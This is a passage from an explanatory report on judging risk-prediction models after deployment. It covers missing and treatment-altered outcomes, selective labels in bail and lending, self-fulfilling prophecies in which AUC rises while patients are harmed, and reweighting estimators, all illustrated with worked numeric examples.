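| PPV | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| NPV | 88% | 99% | 88% |

Counting untested people as healthy leaves the inflated sensitivity at 91%, because it adds no recorded cancers. It also makes the data look complete, so an analyst has no obvious reason to correct the estimate. If doctors ordered biopsies only after abnormal scans, every recorded cancer would follow an abnormal scan, and observed sensitivity would be 100% however many cancers the scans missed. A model whose alerts prompt the confirming test can reach an observed sensitivity of 100% in the same way.

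Testing rates may also differ between groups of patients. Chang and Wiens study this combination under the name "disparate censorship", and cite evidence that doctors test women too little for cardiovascular disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have heart disease, and doctors test 80% of the men and 50% of the women, regardless of who is ill. The database then has 80 cases among men and 50 among women. A model that correctly gives everyone a 10% risk appears to overestimate the risk by a quarter for men and by a factor of two for women. If a developer lowered the women's scores to match the database, doctors who relied on the new scores would test even fewer women.

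These errors shrink when nearly everyone gets the test. About 90% of the 5,301 patients in Chang and Wiens's sepsis data had a blood culture, and the researchers considered that complete enough to treat the recorded outcomes as true. They then hid some results to imitate hospitals that test less. An assessor should first look up the testing rate, separately for patients with and without an alert.

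### Cut-off, late and proxy outcomes

A shop's sales equal demand only until it sells out. Suppose customers want 80, 95 or 125 loaves a day, each equally often, and a forecast of 100 leads the baker to stock 100. Sales are then 80, 95 and 100. The forecast's true average error is about 17 loaves, but measured against sales it is only about 8, because sales stop at 100 on the busiest days and the forecast seems exactly right. Average sales are 92. If the baker takes that as average demand and stocks 92, average sales fall to 88.

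Leaving out the sold-out days makes the estimate worse, since the remaining days average 87.5. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (Chen, Huang and Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this for computing capacity, where a provider that allocates too little sees only the capacity it allocated, not the full demand. A forecaster who learns partly from the periods when capacity sufficed will underestimate average demand, even if the rest of the data are complete. The paper's method instead uses the shortages, since each one shows that demand exceeded capacity. The baker can do something similar by recording when the bread ran out.

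Late outcomes make new models look better than old ones. Suppose 6% of a bank's borrowers eventually default, a third of them within a year. Twelve months after introducing a new model, the bank sees defaults on 2% of the new model's first loans and 6% of the old model's loans, even if the models are equally good. It should compare loans of the same age. It should also check whether the model affects when defaults are recorded. For example, staff may wait two months longer to declare a default when the borrower has a good score.

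Some outcomes take too long to wait for. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) used ten years of breast cancer diagnoses for 54,746 British women. A hospital that wanted this outcome for a new model would have to wait ten years.

Institutions therefore use proxies, such as a missed payment in the first six months for default. Courts use arrests as a proxy for crime because nobody has a complete record of crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* suggests researchers may have neglected the errors proxies introduce because they often assume a proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise.

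Recorded outcomes often differ systematically from actual ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, and the police arrest 60 of them in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and 30 in the other. A model that uses the neighbourhood predicts arrest rates of 6% and 3%, which match the record. A model that ignores it predicts 4.5% for everyone and looks less accurate, although it correctly assigns the two neighbourhoods equal risk. If the police then use the first model's scores to plan their patrols, they will make even more arrests in the neighbourhood they already patrol heavily.

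### What judges know about defendants

Labels are selective when people's judgments determine which outcomes are observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, and the judge may base that decision partly on information that nobody records.

Suppose 200 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal history. In the courtroom, the judge sees that 100 of them have a relative who promises to bring them back. She releases those 100, and 10 fail to appear. She jails the others, 40 of whom would have failed to appear if released. An analyst sees only the recorded features, which are identical for all 200, and the outcomes of those released. A model fitted to these data gives every defendant a 10% risk and is perfectly calibrated on the defendants whose outcomes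 were observed. If the court followed the model and released all 200, it would expect 20 to fail to appear, but 50 would.

Matching released and jailed defendants on their recorded features doesn't help, because they already match. The released defendants can stand in for the jailed ones only if the judge's unrecorded reasons were unrelated to risk. This sometimes happens, because some judges give weight to facts that predict very little, but the data can't show how often.

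Missing outcomes are a problem only when following the model would mean releasing someone whom the judge jailed. If following it would mean jailing someone whom the judge released, the court has that person's outcome and can count what jailing them would have prevented.

### Testing a model on a lenient judge's cases

Lakkaraju and colleagues use this asymmetry in a method called contraction. It requires judges who differ in leniency and a court that assigns cases to them at random, so that defendants are similar on average from one judge to the next, even in ways that nobody records.

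Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The most lenient judge releases 900 defendants, 135 of whom fail to appear. A stricter judge releases 700, and 84 fail to appear. To test how a model would do if it also released 700, the assessor ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and counts the 200 with the highest scores as jailed. If 75 of those 200 failed to appear, the remaining 700 include 60 failures, 24 fewer than under the stricter judge. The outcomes of all 700 are known, so the assessor doesn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done.

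Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), their study and a related one by Kleinberg and colleagues found that algorithms could outperform some judges in reducing recidivism. The same paper calls contraction a heuristic and analyzes more formally what can be learned from judges whose decisions differ.

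The method can't evaluate a model that would release 95% of defendants if no judge released more than 90%. It also relies on one judge's caseload. In the example, the difference of 24 failures has a standard error of about 12. With 250 cases per judge and the same rates, the difference would be 6 with a standard error of about 6, which could easily be due to chance. If the lenient judge works mostly weekends and sees mostly minor offences, the two caseloads aren't comparable.

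Contraction also treats the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed as if the model would have jailed them too. The assessor can check this by scoring them with the model. Suppose it would have released 40 of them. To release 700 in total, it would release only 660 of the 900 the judge released, and perhaps 54 of those failed to appear. The outcomes of the other 40 were never seen, so the model's total could be anywhere from 54 to 94. The stricter judge's 84 falls inside that range, so the model's apparent advantage is no longer certain.

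Such disagreements are likely when judges differ in more than leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a hypothetical example about liability for negligence. One judge finds 59% of people liable and another finds 51%, so the second seems more lenient. But the first judge finds only 5% of careful people liable, while the second finds 45%. Similarly, the bail judge with the highest release rate could also jail the most low-risk defendants, whom a good model would recommend releasing.

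### The range that the data allow

Without several randomly assigned judges, an assessor can still work out how far the missing outcomes could move the result. Suppose a bank accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 5% of them default, which is 30 people. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants would be 30 in 1,000, or 3%. If all of them would have, it would be 430 in 1,000, or 43%. In general, if the bank accepts a share *a* of applicants and a share *d* of those default, the overall rate lies between

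*ad* and *ad* + (1 − *a*)

and the width of the range is 1 − *a*, the share of applicants refused.

Nobody believes that all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, or that none would, but the repayment data alone cannot rule out either extreme. To do that, the assessor needs an assumption or outside information. For instance, assuming that refused applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones raises the bottom of the range from 3% to 5% and leaves the top at 43%.

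Now the bank adopts a stricter threshold and accepts only 400 applicants, of whom 12 default. If a refusal counts as the model's alert, the two thresholds compare like this:

| | 600 accepted, 30 default | 400 accepted, 12 default |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among accepted applicants | 5% | 3% |
| Default rate among all applicants | 3% to 43% | 1.2% to 61.2% |
| NPV (accepted applicants who repay) | 95% | 97% |
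| PPV (refused applicants who would default) | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Sensitivity | 0% to 93% | 0% to 98% |
| Specificity | 59% to 100% | 39% to 100% |

The bank now sees fewer defaults and a higher NPV. But a stricter model leaves less evidence about whether its refusals are right, and the range of possible overall default rates has grown from 40 percentage points to 60.

A larger bank has the same problem. If it accepts 60,000 of 100,000 applicants and 3,000 of those accepted default, the possible default rate across all applicants still ranges from 3% to 43%. The extra data reduce the margin of error on the 5% default rate among accepted applicants from about 1.7 percentage points to about 0.2, but they provide no information about the applicants the bank refused.

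Outside information can greatly narrow the range of possible outcome rates. In the British breast cancer data, 51% of the women had a mammogram during the ten years, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those. On these figures alone, the rate among all the women could be anything from 1.5% to 50.5%. Balachandar and colleagues took an overall rate of 2% from published cancer statistics, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. That rate is only an average, so it doesn't show which of the untested women were at risk, and it holds only if the published rate applies to the women in the study.

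A strict cut-off also removes whole types of people from the data. If no applicant with a score below 600 gets a loan, the bank has no outcomes for people at 550. Chang and Wiens describe similar gaps in medical data when doctors test only patients with certain symptoms, and their own method can't fill those gaps for patients who had no chance of being tested. One way to avoid this is to start with a lenient cut-off. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) treats accepting an applicant partly as a way to learn an outcome. In its simplest case, which ignores differences between applicants, the best policy is a threshold that gets stricter as outcomes accumulate.

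Masked outcomes have worst-case ranges too. In year one at the invented hospital, 200 of the 1,000 alerted patients deteriorated. If staff treated all 1,000, and treatment never causes deterioration, it could have prevented deterioration in any number of the other 800, so underlying PPV lies between 20% and 100%. If a log shows that staff treated only 300 of those 800, the upper limit falls to 50%.

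### An inventory of outcomes

The assessor can collect all this in a table with one row for each decision that the institution makes. For the bank with 1,000 applicants, it might look like this:

| Decision | Applicants | Is the outcome seen? | When? | By whom? | Did the model influence this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan at the standard rate | 450 | Yes | Over the two-year term | Loans department | Yes, it decided who got a loan |
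| Loan at a higher rate | 150 | Masked, because the rate may have caused some defaults | Over the two-year term | Loans department | Yes, it also set the rate |
| Refused, borrowed elsewhere | 120 | Only a proxy, repayment of a different loan | When the credit bureau updates its file | Another lender | Yes, through the refusal |
| Refused, no other loan | 280 | Missing | Never | Nobody | Yes, through the refusal |

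The loans department would report complete outcomes for 600 borrowers. According to the inventory, only 450 of those outcomes can be treated simply as the results of ordinary loans, and the bank will never see any outcome for 280 applicants.

The counts should cover important subgroups separately, because a bank that accepts 60% of applicants overall could accept 75% in one region and 20% in another. The bank can also fill in the table before a new model goes live, by running the old and new models on last year's applications and counting how many applicants would move from one row to another. If 200 would move from approval to refusal, the bank can expect to lose about 200 outcomes a year, and it can decide whether to keep lending to some of these applicants.

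People who work with the records should check the entries in the third column. An assessor at a hospital could pull the files of 20 patients who never had the test and see whether the database shows a blank or a negative result for them. An assessor at the bank could check what the system displays for a loan that is only six months old. If it displays "no default", every recent loan will count as a success until the assessor adds the date on which its outcome becomes final. For a two-year loan made in March 2027, that date is March 2029.

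## Choosing what good performance means once predictions guide action

After listing the available outcome data, an assessor still has to decide what to compare them with. A hospital may want to know how many intensive care beds it will need tonight, whether its model needs repair, or whether it should stop using the model. Each question calls for a different measure, and a model can improve on one measure while getting worse on another.

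### Three targets

Accuracy in use is how closely the model's scores match the outcomes that occur while staff are using it. Observed performance is the usual estimate of accuracy in use, and is exact if every outcome is recorded. Underlying performance is how closely the same scores match the outcomes that would have occurred without the model. The effect of using the model is the difference between those two sets of outcomes, regardless of the scores, such as how many more people lived, repaid or graduated than would have without it.

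A bed manager needs to know the model's accuracy in use, because patients whose treatment keeps them out of intensive care don't need beds there. An engineer deciding whether to repair the model needs to know its underlying performance, and whoever decides whether to keep using it needs to know its effect.

The invented hospital from the first section shows how these can differ. Its model got worse in year two, and the table shows both versions of that year, one in which staff stopped acting on alerts and one in which they kept acting on them.

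| | Year one | Year two, staff stop acting | Year two, staff keep acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV in use | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Underlying PPV | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Deteriorations averted | 200 | 0 | 150 |
| Deteriorations that occurred | 300 | 400 | 250 |

When staff stop acting, accuracy in use rises while underlying performance and the effect both fall. When they keep acting, the hospital has its fewest deteriorations, but only because fewer patients would have deteriorated without the model. The model averts 50 fewer deteriorations than in year one. Measuring the model's effect therefore requires comparing the number of bad outcomes with the number that would have occurred without it.

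*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) notes that publications on clinical risk models have risen nearly fourfold over three decades, but only a small fraction evaluate how the models affect patients. It also points out that an evaluator must first specify how the predictions are meant to change care. A score affects patients only through the care that follows from it, so the same model can help patients under one treatment rule and harm them under another.

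### A harmful model with a rising AUC

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer patients. The hospital decides to reserve it for those who will live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

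Suppose there are 1,000 patients, half with slow tumours and half with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without. A slow tumour counts as a prediction of survival.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 350 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
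| Survivors with fast tumours | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (survivors who had slow tumours) | 350 of 600, or 58% | 350 of 500, or 70% |
| Specificity (deaths among fast tumours) | 250 of 400, or 62.5% | 350 of 500, or 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because 100 more people die, all of whom the model had predicted would do badly. Each extra death therefore makes its ranking look better. Underlying AUC stays at 0.60 because the hospital would have kept treating everyone without the model, so even perfect tracking of underlying performance would not have revealed a problem.

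The harm also depends on what the hospital did before. A hospital that had never offered radiotherapy would have had 50% survival and an AUC of 0.70 both before and after deployment, so it would have lost no patients by adopting the model. Its records after deployment would still be identical to those of the first hospital, which lost 100 patients by adopting it.

### When a change in AUC means harm

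Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature to predict a yes-or-no outcome and there is one treatment. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The share of patients with the feature stays the same.

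A model can be self-fulfilling, meaning its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and also harmful, meaning some group's expected outcome is worse than under the earlier policy. When deployment changes only one group's treatment, a model that harms that group also lowers the average outcome of all patients.

That fact is also what makes the AUC informative here. If the patients with the worse prognosis are the ones whose treatment changed, the AUC can rise only if they now do even worse. If the change affected the patients with the better prognosis, the AUC can rise only if they now do even better. This gives four cases:

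| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | Whose treatment changes | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prognosis | Treat everyone | Worse prognosis, who lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Better prognosis | Treat no one | Better prognosis, who gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| Worse prognosis | Treat everyone | Better prognosis, who lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| Worse prognosis | Treat no one | Worse prognosis, who gain it | Harm | Benefit |

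The radiotherapy hospital is in the first row. A hospital that starts giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients is in the last row, and if the drug works, the model's AUC falls.

A model with a high AUC on past data can harm patients as easily as one with a low AUC. Testing the model at another hospital does not protect them either if the test measures only accuracy.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues ran a numerical experiment to see whether harm required unusual conditions. They varied how common the feature was, how much it affected the outcome and how much the treatment helped each group. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, even when the treatment helped patients on average, and the AUC of some of these models rose by more than 0.1. The experiment did not measure how often the problem occurs in hospitals.

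A model may cause harm through a policy its developers did not intend. pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea* quotes an example from Ewen Harrison of the University of Edinburgh, in which doctors plan to use a model of recovery after knee replacement to decide who needs intensive rehabilitation. Because places are scarce, the doctors instead reserve them mainly for the patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly, which seems to confirm the predictions.

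Past neglect can set off the same process. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 30% to 60% in each of two equally large groups, but doctors have been treating everyone in the first group and only half of the second. Survival is then 60% in the first group and 45% in the second, even though the second group is no sicker and responds just as well to treatment. An accurate model will predict this difference, and a hospital that treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50% will stop treating the second group. That group's survival then falls to 30%, while the model's AUC rises from 0.58 to 0.65.

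### What calibration can reveal

Calibration is better than AUC at revealing the problem in the radiotherapy example. A model fitted to the hospital's past patients predicts 70% survival for slow tumours and 50% for fast ones. After deployment, only 30% of patients with fast tumours survive, and comparing this with the predicted 50% would show that something had gone wrong. But the hospital could respond by recalibrating the model to predict 30% for fast tumours, which would make the predictions accurate again and leave those patients untreated.

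The reason calibration reacts is a short piece of algebra, which van Amsterdam and colleagues give in an appendix to the 2023 preprint. For patients with the same feature value,

change in outcome rate = (new share treated − old share treated) × (rate if treated − rate if untreated)

For fast tumours the change is (0 − 1) × (50% − 30%), or −20 percentage points. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, its prediction equals both the old rate and the new rate, so the change is zero. One of the two factors must then be zero, so either doctors treat these patients as they did before or the treatment makes no difference to them.

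Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This is too strong if the predicted outcome isn't the only thing that matters. Suppose the radiotherapy hospital had treated only the fast tumours. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% in the two groups, and the model would have been calibrated throughout. But 500 people with slow tumours would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them, as the experts had wanted.

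Van Amsterdam and colleagues' result also requires calibration at every score, meaning that the average outcome among people given the same score matches that score. Matching only the overall averages isn't enough, because gains in one group can cancel losses in another. If a model uses one yes-or-no feature and gives each value a different score, calibration at every score ensures calibration for each kind of patient. But a real model often gives the same score to different kinds of people, so gains and losses can still cancel. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older patients all have a risk and a score of 40%, and the hospital starts treating all of them. If treatment lowers the risk to 30% for the younger patients and raises it to 50% for the older ones, there are still 80 events among the 200. The model remains calibrated at that score even though 10 fewer younger patients and 10 more older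 patients have the event.

Even when predictions match outcomes for each kind of patient, they match only on average, so the match can't rule out a treatment that saves five people with slow tumours and kills five others. The argument also assumes that nothing else changed. A bad winter could raise the risk by as much as a new treatment lowers it, leaving a useful model perfectly calibrated.

### How far the results carry over to real models

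The four-case table depends heavily on its assumptions. Most models use many features and produce many different scores, and most doctors treated some patients before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave both complications to future work, but small examples show that either one can make the table wrong.

With three groups of patients instead of two, AUC can fall when a policy does harm, even though the first row of the table links such a fall to a benefit. Suppose survival is 80% among 200 patients with a good prognosis and 40% among 400 with a poor one, whether or not they are treated. Another 400 in the middle have 60% survival with treatment and 40% without. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only the 200 with the best prognosis, 80 more patients die, all from the middle group. AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.63 because the model still ranks the middle group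 above the poor one, although their survival is now the same.

Now go back to two groups of equal size, but suppose that the hospital had enough machines to treat only half of each. Survival was 60% in the group with the better prognosis and 40% in the other. The model then directs all the treatment to the first group. Whether this helps depends on who gains more from treatment:

| | Better-prognosis patients gain more | Worse-prognosis patients gain more |
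|---|---|---|
| Survival with better prognosis, treated / untreated | 75% / 45% | 65% / 55% |
| Survival with worse prognosis, treated / untreated | 45% / 35% | 55% / 25% |
| Overall survival, before → after | 50% → 55% | 50% → 45% |
| AUC, before → after | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.70 |

The AUC rises by the same amount in both cases, even though using the model saves 50 people per 1,000 in one and harms 50 per 1,000 in the other. Because treatment has changed for both groups, the AUC no longer shows which group's outcomes changed.

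The warning against reading a high AUC as a sign of benefit still holds, and if anything these complications strengthen it. But they also mean that we can't infer benefit or harm from whether the AUC rises or falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to look for damage after a hospital has deployed a model without proper evaluation, and they don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

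### Falling accuracy as a sign of success

The opposite of the radiotherapy case is a model whose accuracy falls because it helps people, which van Amsterdam and colleagues call "beneficial self-defeating". With the same survival rates, a hospital that has never offered radiotherapy has 50% survival, and the model's AUC is 0.70. If the hospital starts treating the fast tumours, survival rises to 60% and AUC falls to 0.60.

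*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of each kind. In one, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. As at the invented hospital, the successful treatment makes the prediction look like a false alarm in the record.

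The other example is ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital doesn't offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, they die, and a model refitted to the new data predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital won't learn whether it could save such patients, because none of them receive it.

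As with the life-support patients in the previous section, these patients' deaths seem to prove the model right. Of every 100 patients, 91 would have died under the earlier policy, and all 100 die under the new one. Checking calibration could in principle reveal the difference between 9% and 0% survival, but only slowly. Even if the true survival rate is 9%, there is a 15% chance that nobody in a group of 20 survives, and it takes 32 patients to bring that chance below 5%. A single intensive care unit might take years to see that many.

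High risk is a reason to treat septic shock but a reason to withhold ECMO. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a high risk of death may mean ECMO is futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who can't have a transplant, while a stem-cell transplant patient with a similar risk might benefit. A single risk figure can't distinguish these patients. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model meant to guide treatment should estimate the risk under each treatment option. For fast-growing tumours, the estimates would be 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without, and for slow-growing ones 70% either way. These estimates would have shown doctors that withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours lowers survival. Producing them requires either large randomised trials with detailed patient data or observational data that record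 every factor affecting both treatment and outcome, which hospitals rarely have.

Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If a kidney injury model looks less accurate over time while clinicians follow it closely, the decline may be a sign of success. Recording adherence helps with the septic shock example, but in the ECMO example patients die because clinicians follow the model closely. Adherence shows that a model is influencing care, but the assessor still has to find out whether that care is good.

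A vendor could attribute any poor result to successful prevention, but arithmetic helps limit this excuse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that benefit to patients could partly explain the low accuracy found in studies such as the validation of the sepsis model mentioned earlier, which missed 67% of cases. Suppose the model's underlying sensitivity was 60%. Of every 100 patients who would have developed sepsis without intervention, it would flag 60 and miss 40. For those 40 to make up 67% of recorded cases, staff would have had to prevent sepsis in about 40 of the 60 flagged patients. The hospital's total sepsis cases would then also have fallen by about 40%, which is easy to check.

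### Whether to monitor accuracy or outcomes

Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the monitoring envisaged by the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focuses on predictive performance, and they want the focus to shift to treatment decisions and patient outcomes. Dr Parikh takes a similar view in an HMP Global Learning Network interview about risk models at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. He considers area under the curve (AUC) and positive predictive value (PPV) useful but would also track how decisions change and which patients they affect.

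*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* gives common advice: when a hospital detects worse performance, it should review, recalibrate, retrain, restrict or withdraw the system, depending on the risk. Its broad list of things to monitor includes clinical outcomes and how often staff override the model. But a hospital that withdrew a model just because its AUC fell would switch off the septic shock model, whose AUC fell because it worked, and keep the ECMO model.

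Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, accept that observed accuracy is misleading. They simulated clinicians treating additional patients because of alerts from a published model based on health records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, observed AUC dropped sharply, even though the model's predictions were as good as before. In further simulations, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points put observed sensitivity off by about 40% and observed PPV off by about 65%.

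They disagree about the remedy. Outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians don't trust the model or because the condition it predicts has no effective treatment. Any improvement may be due to the season or another change in practice. Ansari and colleagues would rather estimate the model's underlying performance than judge it by changes in outcomes, using the measured effect of the treatment to adjust the recorded outcomes.

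Their objection is strong when outcomes are used to judge the model itself. In the invented hospital, deteriorations fell from 300 in year one to 250 in the version of year two where staff kept acting on alerts, so someone watching only outcomes would have missed that the model was getting worse. A modest benefit is also hard to detect. If a model averts 20 of 500 deteriorations a year, that drop is smaller than the difference of about 30 that chance alone typically produces between two years. Van Amsterdam and colleagues concede that other changes happening at the same time can distort before-and-after comparisons, and would prefer a randomised comparison of staff with and without the model.

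Despite this objection, accuracy is still a poor test of whether a model helps people. In the radiotherapy example, 100 more people died even though the model's underlying performance never changed. The hospital could have caught this by monitoring decisions, because the share of patients with fast tumours who received radiotherapy fell from 100% to zero as soon as it adopted the model. It could have measured that share six months before the survival data were available, without estimating what would have happened otherwise. But whether a change in decisions is good or bad depends on what the treatment does, so the hospital would also have needed to know that fast tumours respond to radiotherapy.

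Much of the disagreement disappears once each side names the decision it has in mind. Ansari and colleagues want to know when a model needs repair, while van Amsterdam and colleagues want to know whether patients are better off. Siddiqi, Mamdani and Celi, in a review for PLOS Digital Health, likewise treat performance monitoring as only one of three activities in evaluating clinical AI. Institutions often do none of this systematically. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose formal statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. These tests would make monitoring more reliable, but a hospital would still have to choose which kind of performance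 to test.

### Writing the target down before deployment

An institution can avoid some of this confusion by stating in advance who will act on the score, what they will do differently, what the alternative is, and which outcomes should change. The radiotherapy hospital might have written, "Compared with treating everyone, using the model will halve the number of patients who have radiotherapy, without lowering six-month survival below 60%." This target includes a comparison and accounts for side effects, which the survival model leaves out. Writing it would also have prompted someone to ask whether the patients about to lose radiotherapy were the ones it helped.

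The hospital could then have calculated what accuracy to expect if the plan succeeded. If the patients losing radiotherapy had gained nothing from it, survival in both groups would not change and AUC would stay at 0.60. A rise to 0.70 would have been a reason to investigate. A hospital introducing a septic shock model should do the same calculation and expect observed PPV to fall by the share of events that staff avert. If PPV holds steady, either the alerts aren't preventing any events or something else has changed.

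## Estimating performance from missing and altered outcomes

An assessor has to estimate a model's underlying performance from a record in which some outcomes are missing and treatment has altered others. Worst-case ranges are usually too wide to support a conclusion, and narrowing them requires assumptions about the unseen outcomes. The most common methods assume that the record contains every factor that influenced a decision and is related to the outcome. Other methods avoid this assumption, but they give only a range or need an unusual source of data.

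### Reweighting the recorded outcomes

Suppose a hospital has 800 younger patients and 200 older ones, and wants to know how often a diagnostic model is wrong. Doctors order the confirming test for half of the younger patients and a quarter of the older ones. The model is wrong for 40 of the 400 younger patients tested and 15 of the 50 older ones, which is 55 errors in 450 patients, or 12%. But older patients make up 20% of all patients and only 11% of those tested, so this figure gives them too little weight.

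Reweighting makes each tested patient stand for all the patients like them. A younger patient counts twice, because doctors tested one in two, and an older patient counts four times. The estimate becomes (40 × 2 + 15 × 4) / 1,000, or 14%. In general,

average error = (1/n) × the sum of error / π(x) over everyone with a recorded outcome

where n is the number of people with or without an outcome, and π(x) is the share of people with features x whose outcome is on record. For sensitivity or PPV, the analyst applies the same weights to the numerator and the denominator. The Begg and Greenes correction for verification bias is a case of this method.

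The estimate is right only if tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same risk, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. It fails if people decide whom to test based on something unrecorded that is also related to the outcome, as when the bail judge released the defendants whose relatives had come to court.

Reweighting can also deal with masked outcomes, by using untreated patients to represent treated ones. Suppose a log at the invented hospital shows that in year one staff treated 800 of the 1,000 alerted patients and ran out of time for the other 200. In total, 120 of the treated patients (15%) and 80 of the untreated patients (40%) deteriorated. If the 200 were otherwise like the rest, the estimate of underlying PPV is 40%, which matches the true value in this example.

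Now suppose staff left those 200 untreated because they looked well, and only 40 of them deteriorated, along with 160 of the treated patients. Both groups have an event rate of 20%, so reweighting gives a PPV of 20% and the treatment appears to do nothing. But 360 of the treated patients would have deteriorated without treatment, so the underlying PPV is still 40%. The record would look the same if staff had given a useless treatment to 800 patients chosen at random.

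The formula also requires positivity, meaning every kind of person must have some chance of getting the decision that reveals the outcome. A strict threshold violates this requirement. If a bank refuses every applicant with a score below 600, π(x) is zero for all of them and the formula divides by zero. An analyst could fit a curve to the defaults above 600 and extend it to lower scores, but the estimate would depend on the shape chosen for the curve.

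Exceptions to the rule can hide the problem. Suppose 200 applicants score below 600, and loan officers approve 20 of them anyway because they have a guarantor. One of the 20 defaults. The formula can now be applied because π(x) is 10%, and it gives an estimate of 10 defaults among the 200. But the officers picked those 20 because they were safer than their scores suggested, and perhaps 50 of the 200 would default. The exceptions restore positivity but violate exchangeability. If the bank recorded guarantors, exchangeability would be more plausible, but the applicants without a guarantor would again have no outcomes.

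An assessor can partly check positivity by counting how many people at each score got each decision. Exchangeability has no such test.

### When the population changes too

A hospital that wants to adopt a model may have outcomes only from another hospital, where the patients were different and doctors tested them selectively. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems by multiplying two weights:

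(share of such patients at the new hospital / share at the old one) × 1/π(x)

Suppose 40% of the new hospital's patients are younger and 60% are older, compared with 80% and 20% at the hospital above. A tested younger patient then has a weight of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and a tested older patient has a weight of 3 × 4 = 12.

| Correction | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Selective testing only | 14% |
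| Different population only | 19% |
| Both | 22% |

The estimate in the last row is correct if exchangeability and positivity hold and patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals. Its margin of error is about 8 percentage points, because the 50 tested older patients account for 18 of the 22 points.

Ulichney and Coston therefore add a second model, which predicts how often the diagnostic model is wrong for each kind of patient. They average its predictions over the new hospital's patients, then use the weighted outcomes to correct that average. Suppose the second model predicts an error rate of 25% for older patients instead of the true 30%, which makes the average 19%. Among the older patients tested, the diagnostic model was wrong 5 points more often than predicted. Older patients make up 60% of the new hospital's patients, so the correction adds 3 points and gives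 22%. If the analyst also puts the testing rate for older patients at 27.5% instead of 25%, the result is 21.7%. The remaining error depends on the product of the two mistakes, so it is small unless both are large.

Ulichney and Coston tried this on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They trained a model on one hospital's patients and estimated its error at three hospitals with a different mix of ages and ethnic groups. With simulated outcomes, for which they could calculate the true error, the combined method had the least bias at all three. Its advantage in overall accuracy was less consistent. Correcting only for the population did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for testing did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods.

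With real laboratory results, the uncorrected error estimate for a blood marker of heart trouble was well below the combined estimate at two of the hospitals. The true error is unknown, so this shows only that the correction can change the estimate. In separate simulations where a hidden factor influenced both testing and outcomes, every method became more biased as the factor grew stronger.

### Undoing the effect of treatment

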